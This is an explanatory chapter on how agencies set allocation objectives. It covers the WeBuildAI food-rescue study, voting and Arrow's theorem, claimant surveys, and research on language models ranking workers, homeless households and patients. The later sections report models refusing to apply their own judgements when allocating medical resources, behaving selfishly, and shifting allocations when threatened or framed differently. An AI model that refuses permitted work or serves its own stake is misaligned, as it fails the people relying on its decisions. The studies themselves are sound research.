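| A | 50% | 40 minutes | 2 |
| B | 30% | 15 minutes | 3 |
| C | 25% | 20 minutes | 1 |

Pantry B beats pantry C on every principle, so B should come before C. The principles do not determine where A belongs, because A serves the poorest area but is the furthest away. Longer lists of principles leave more pairs undecided. If the principles are unrelated, two of them will rank half of all pairs of applicants in the same order, three will do so for a quarter of pairs, and six for only one pair in 32.

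Ranking the principles, as FRAIA recommends for objectives, produces an order. If poverty strictly comes first, the food goes to A. But the charity would also have to send a driver 25 minutes farther to reach a pantry with a poverty rate one percentage point higher. Two pantries seldom have exactly the same poverty rate, so the other principles would almost never affect the decision.

The charity needs an exchange rate between driving time and poverty. If it considers a minute of driving as important as one percentage point of poverty, and ignores waiting time, A scores 50 − 40 = 10 and B scores 30 − 15 = 15, so B gets the food. If a minute counts for only half a point, A scores 30 and B scores 22.5, so A gets it. The order changes at 0.8 points a minute, and the charity can't tell from its list of principles whether the rate should be above or below that.

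### Learning exchange rates from choices

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food from donors such as grocery stores. Its dispatchers assign each donation to an organisation such as a pantry or shelter, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. One-fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember those they had dealt with recently. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute the food more fairly.

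In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity design the algorithm for allocating its donations. The researchers built models for 23 participants: three of the charity's employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. Each participant chose which recipient should get a donation in 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients. The descriptions of the recipients covered eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate, income, access to fresh food and recent donations.

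The researchers then fitted a separate model to each participant's choices. It gives a recipient with features x the score

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

where βᵢ is a list of participant i's weights, one for each factor. Like the method that recovered PROGRESA's weights, it assumes that people usually but not always choose the higher score, and looks for the weights that best explain the choices. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Someone with a weight of 1 on each percentage point of poverty and −0.5 on each minute of driving would send the carload to pantry A.

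Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose between their rule and the model learned from their choices. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule. Across 14 of them, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of choices in 50 new pairs, ranging from 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an earlier paper on the approach, puts the accuracy of the charity's models at roughly 90%. Even a good model would therefore sometimes vote differently from the person it represented.

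The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee concentrated on travel time when she compared pairs, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, but favoured poverty and income when she wrote a rule. She kept the learned model because she thought it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, although it predicted only 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case decisions. Treating one answer as the person's true values and the other as an error would be a mistake. An agency that asked only for comparisons or only for rules would influence the objective by that choice.

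### From 23 rankings to one

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, a model gives m − k points to the one it ranks in position k. The organisation with the most points comes first.

The models had unequal votes. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's votes were divided equally among its members, so an employee had about 15 votes out of 100, someone from a recipient organisation had 3 and a donor had just under 2.

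These voting weights determine how much each participant's opinion counts, while welfare weights determine how much each recipient's benefit counts. A donor whose vote has little weight may still want all the food to go to the poorest areas. Even when participants help set the voting weights, someone has to choose how to combine their proposals. The researchers averaged them, which gave everyone an equal say at that step. If they had given employees a larger say there too, the final shares might have been different.

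### Arrow's theorem

Combining rankings can fail even when everyone's ranking makes sense. Suppose an employee ranks the pantries A, B, C, a pantry manager ranks them B, C, A, and a volunteer ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which each pantry loses to another.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, and required them to meet three conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two. No one person's preferences may always determine the group's. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule can meet all three.

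The Borda count breaks the condition about A and B because a third option can change their order. Suppose three models rank the pantries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B receives the food. If C closes early that day, A beats B by three votes to two, although no participant has changed their mind about A or B. This could happen in Pittsburgh, because Lee and colleagues removed organisations that could not take a type of food or would soon close. It hardly matters for a carload of bread, but a public agency would find it harder to explain to an applicant that she lost her place because somebody else withdrew.

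Giving some people more votes does not avoid the theorem, because it is the same as duplicating those voters in the count. With enough extra votes, one person becomes a dictator.

Using scores can avoid this problem, because the theorem covers only rules based on rankings. If the charity added up the participants' scores for each pantry, the totals for A and B would be the same whether or not C was open. But, as with the well-being of the five applicants, adding scores requires a common scale, or whoever has the largest numbers will have the most influence. The charity could rescale everyone's scores so that the worst conceivable recipient gets 0 and the best gets 100. That treats everyone as caring equally about the difference between the two, which is reasonable for a vote but is still a comparison between people. Basing the scale on only the pantries available that day would bring back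 the original problem, since C's absence could change the scale.

Agreement between people also makes voting easier. All the participants preferred to help areas with more poverty, and they mostly disagreed about how to balance the factors. If recipients differed only in poverty and distance, and everyone favored poorer areas and shorter drives, majority voting between these models could not produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The participants could be ordered by how much they cared about distance relative to poverty, and the middle participant would always be in the majority. This is not guaranteed with eight factors.

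### Who got the food

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The table compares the algorithm's choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half with the fewest donations | About 5% | About 20% |
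| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more equally than the charity's dispatchers had and sent more food to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. The charity had feared that fairness would mean longer drives, but the dispatchers' allocations were evidently far enough from the best possible that the algorithm could improve both.

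For the same reason, the results are weak evidence about the value of participation. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with dispatchers and with a random draw, which was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. A vote among staff alone, or a simple rule that favoured poor areas within a few miles, might have done as well as the full process. The simulation also included only some of the dispatchers' practical constraints, and it recorded where the food would have gone but not whether fewer people would have gone hungry.

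The stronger evidence for participation is that the people involved accepted the result. They thought the process was fair, and about half came to think better of the charity. Most were glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice from the algorithm's top 12 organisations. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. The dispatchers' ordinary decisions would have hidden this disagreement.

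412 Food Rescue is a charity, and no pantry has a legal right to a particular carload, so the organization could reasonably give its own employees nearly half the votes. A public agency that did so would face the objection that officials were voting on other people's benefits. A vote also could not override a legal entitlement such as the right to South Africa's grant.

### Whose values count

The people who ate the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and they generally did not know where the food came from, so Lee and colleagues relied on pantry staff to represent them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attributed to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more widely later. Researchers still use the participants' choices to test new methods. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*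 (2026), for example, draws on 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants.

In surveys about benefit decisions, reported in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found that relying on other people to speak for those affected is risky. Participants in two of the surveys considered an AI system that would decide claims faster than a public servant but wrongly refuse more of them. They rated preferences from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the others tried to answer as a member of the opposite group would.

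| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who claimed benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrongful refusals accepted for a decision one week faster | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

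In the British survey, people earned three pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's average, but non-claimants still overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed more accurately if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits. Pantry staff meet their clients regularly and may understand them better than an acquaintance would, but nobody tested this in Pittsburgh.

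In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave accuracy about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about half as much. This does not fit the obvious explanation for claimants' reluctance, which is that they have more to lose from mistakes. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise. Being able to appeal may not be one of them, since mentioning a right of appeal had no statistically significant effect on people's preferences in the British survey.

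A gap of 6 points on a 100-point scale is small, and there was plenty of disagreement within each group. How an agency averages the answers could still matter. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that followed the overall average would give claimants about a fifth of the say over decisions about their own income. Taxpayers have a legitimate interest too, and some of them will claim benefits later. But the Pittsburgh participants were right that influence should depend on a person's role, and claimants' role in a benefit system is a good reason to give them more than a proportional share.

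### Language models as allocators

A language model can rank applicants without anyone specifying weights. To find out what values such a ranking would reflect, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models distribute tasks among 12 recipients in a simulated community. The recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and the tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. Each task counted as a work opportunity, so a recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it received.

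The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers divided by cost, where longer answers cost more. They measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They multiplied efficiency by equality to get an overall score. They also tried simple rules in place of a model.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
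| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose among the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Choose the recipient with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, because they favoured productive recipients and accepted severe inequality. It would be fairer to say that the models concentrated work on a few recipients without getting the full benefit of doing so. A utilitarian adds up welfare, which here means tasks received, and so has no reason to prefer the most productive workers. The models were also not especially good at maximising output. The simple efficiency rule achieved far more than any of them, and random choice had a better overall score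 than 15 of the 20.

Some of this may come from the study's design. Shi and colleagues found that models ranked highly for conversation relied too much on the recipients' initial ability ratings and too little on their results. But each model was shown only the three most recent rounds of a simulation lasting about 100, which made it hard to learn from results. The models' rankings also depend on the formula for the overall score, in which a 10% loss of equality cancels out a proportional gain of about 11% in efficiency.

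The wording of the instructions changed the allocations. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They also tried to persuade ten of the models to allocate more equally. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, with its equality score rising by 0.23 when it was threatened with penalties. An official who changed a sentence in the prompt could therefore change the objective without realising it.

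### Judging real households

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) moved from simulated workers to homeless households in St. Louis. They first gave eight models the same ten pairs of households that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier study. In each pair, one household would get transitional housing and the other emergency shelter. When people saw predictions of who would become homeless again, some favoured the household at higher risk and others the one at lower risk.

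The models divided in the same way, but less evenly. Given only the predictions, seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the higher-risk one. American policy is to put the most vulnerable first. The prompt referred to household need but contained no instruction to put the neediest first, so an agency using this prompt would have set its objective through its choice of model.

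The researchers then had two small models rank 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people from their answers to the vulnerability questionnaire. The data were confidential, so they used only models that could run on their own computers. They ran each model twice, and the correlation between its two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each run used a random sample of about 40% of the possible pairs, which may explain part of the instability.

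The correlations with the official questionnaire scores were also weak, between −0.20 and 0.22. The questionnaire predicted harm poorly in Los Angeles, so these weak correlations alone don't show that the models ranked households badly. All six correlations between the Llama model's rankings and the questionnaire scores were negative, perhaps because the prompt asked which household should get transitional housing and the researchers interpreted the answer as the more vulnerable one. If Llama was choosing the households most likely to succeed, the negative correlations reflect a different objective rather than a failure to recognise vulnerability. Neither model predicted caseworkers' decisions well, and the questionnaire did somewhat better for single adults.

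A follow-up study examined whether models contradict themselves. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted the triples in which a model put household A before B, B before C and C before A. This is the circle from the voting example, except that here a single judge produces it. If r is the share of triples that are circular, then for a large group the consistency score is approximately

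ζ = 1 − 4r.

A judge who never makes circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, scores 1. Choosing at random within each pair makes a quarter of the triples circular on average, which corresponds to a score of 0.

The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on emergency patients. Llama was the most consistent by this measure in every dataset. Qwen was the least consistent in most of them, yet its final rankings changed least from one run to the next. Adding more households made the rankings more stable but left the share of circular triples about the same. A ranking can therefore be stable even when the judgements behind it conflict, and an agency would miss the conflicts if it checked only whether repeated runs gave the same list. A household's place may then depend on how the software resolves those conflicts.

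### More recent models

Studies from 2026 do not support the idea that language models generally favour efficiency over equality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on medical decisions in which ethical principles conflicted. All of them chose justice most often, with win rates from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3, and they usually understood justice as equal distribution rather than priority for need. Justice had a win rate of about 69% with GPT-4.1, which had distributed work very unequally in the 2025 simulation. The difference probably comes from the setting, because the simulation involved workers with performance records rather than sick patients.

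*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that language models judge people's moral responsibility much as humans do, but refuse to use these judgements when allocating scarce medical resources. They refuse more strongly when they reason for longer, which fits the finding that DeepSeek-V3 allocated less equally when it had to be brief. Whether the refusal is a fault depends on one's values. Many doctors would also refuse to move a patient down a waiting list for having smoked, while some members of the public would approve of moving the patient down.

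In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in matched scenarios where the one judging had a stake in the outcome. The models preferred stricter fairness constraints than people did but also behaved more selfishly, and their answers depended on how the information was framed. Further training on existing data did little to align them with human judgements. Even if it had worked, someone would still have had to decide whose judgements the models should match, and Dong and colleagues' surveys suggest that those of claimants and the general public would differ.

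The models named in the medical study date from 2025 or earlier, and the St. Louis rankings came from models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Today's strongest models would probably contradict themselves less, but they could still be biased in the same way every time, which Pokharel and colleagues' checks cannot detect. An agency could give a model a clear instruction, such as to put the households at greatest risk first, and test whether it complies. Spelling out the target worked in Zhang and Coston's experiment. To write that instruction, the agency itself would have to choose between need and gain. It could then compare the model with a simple score that follows the same instruction and that a caseworker can check by hand.
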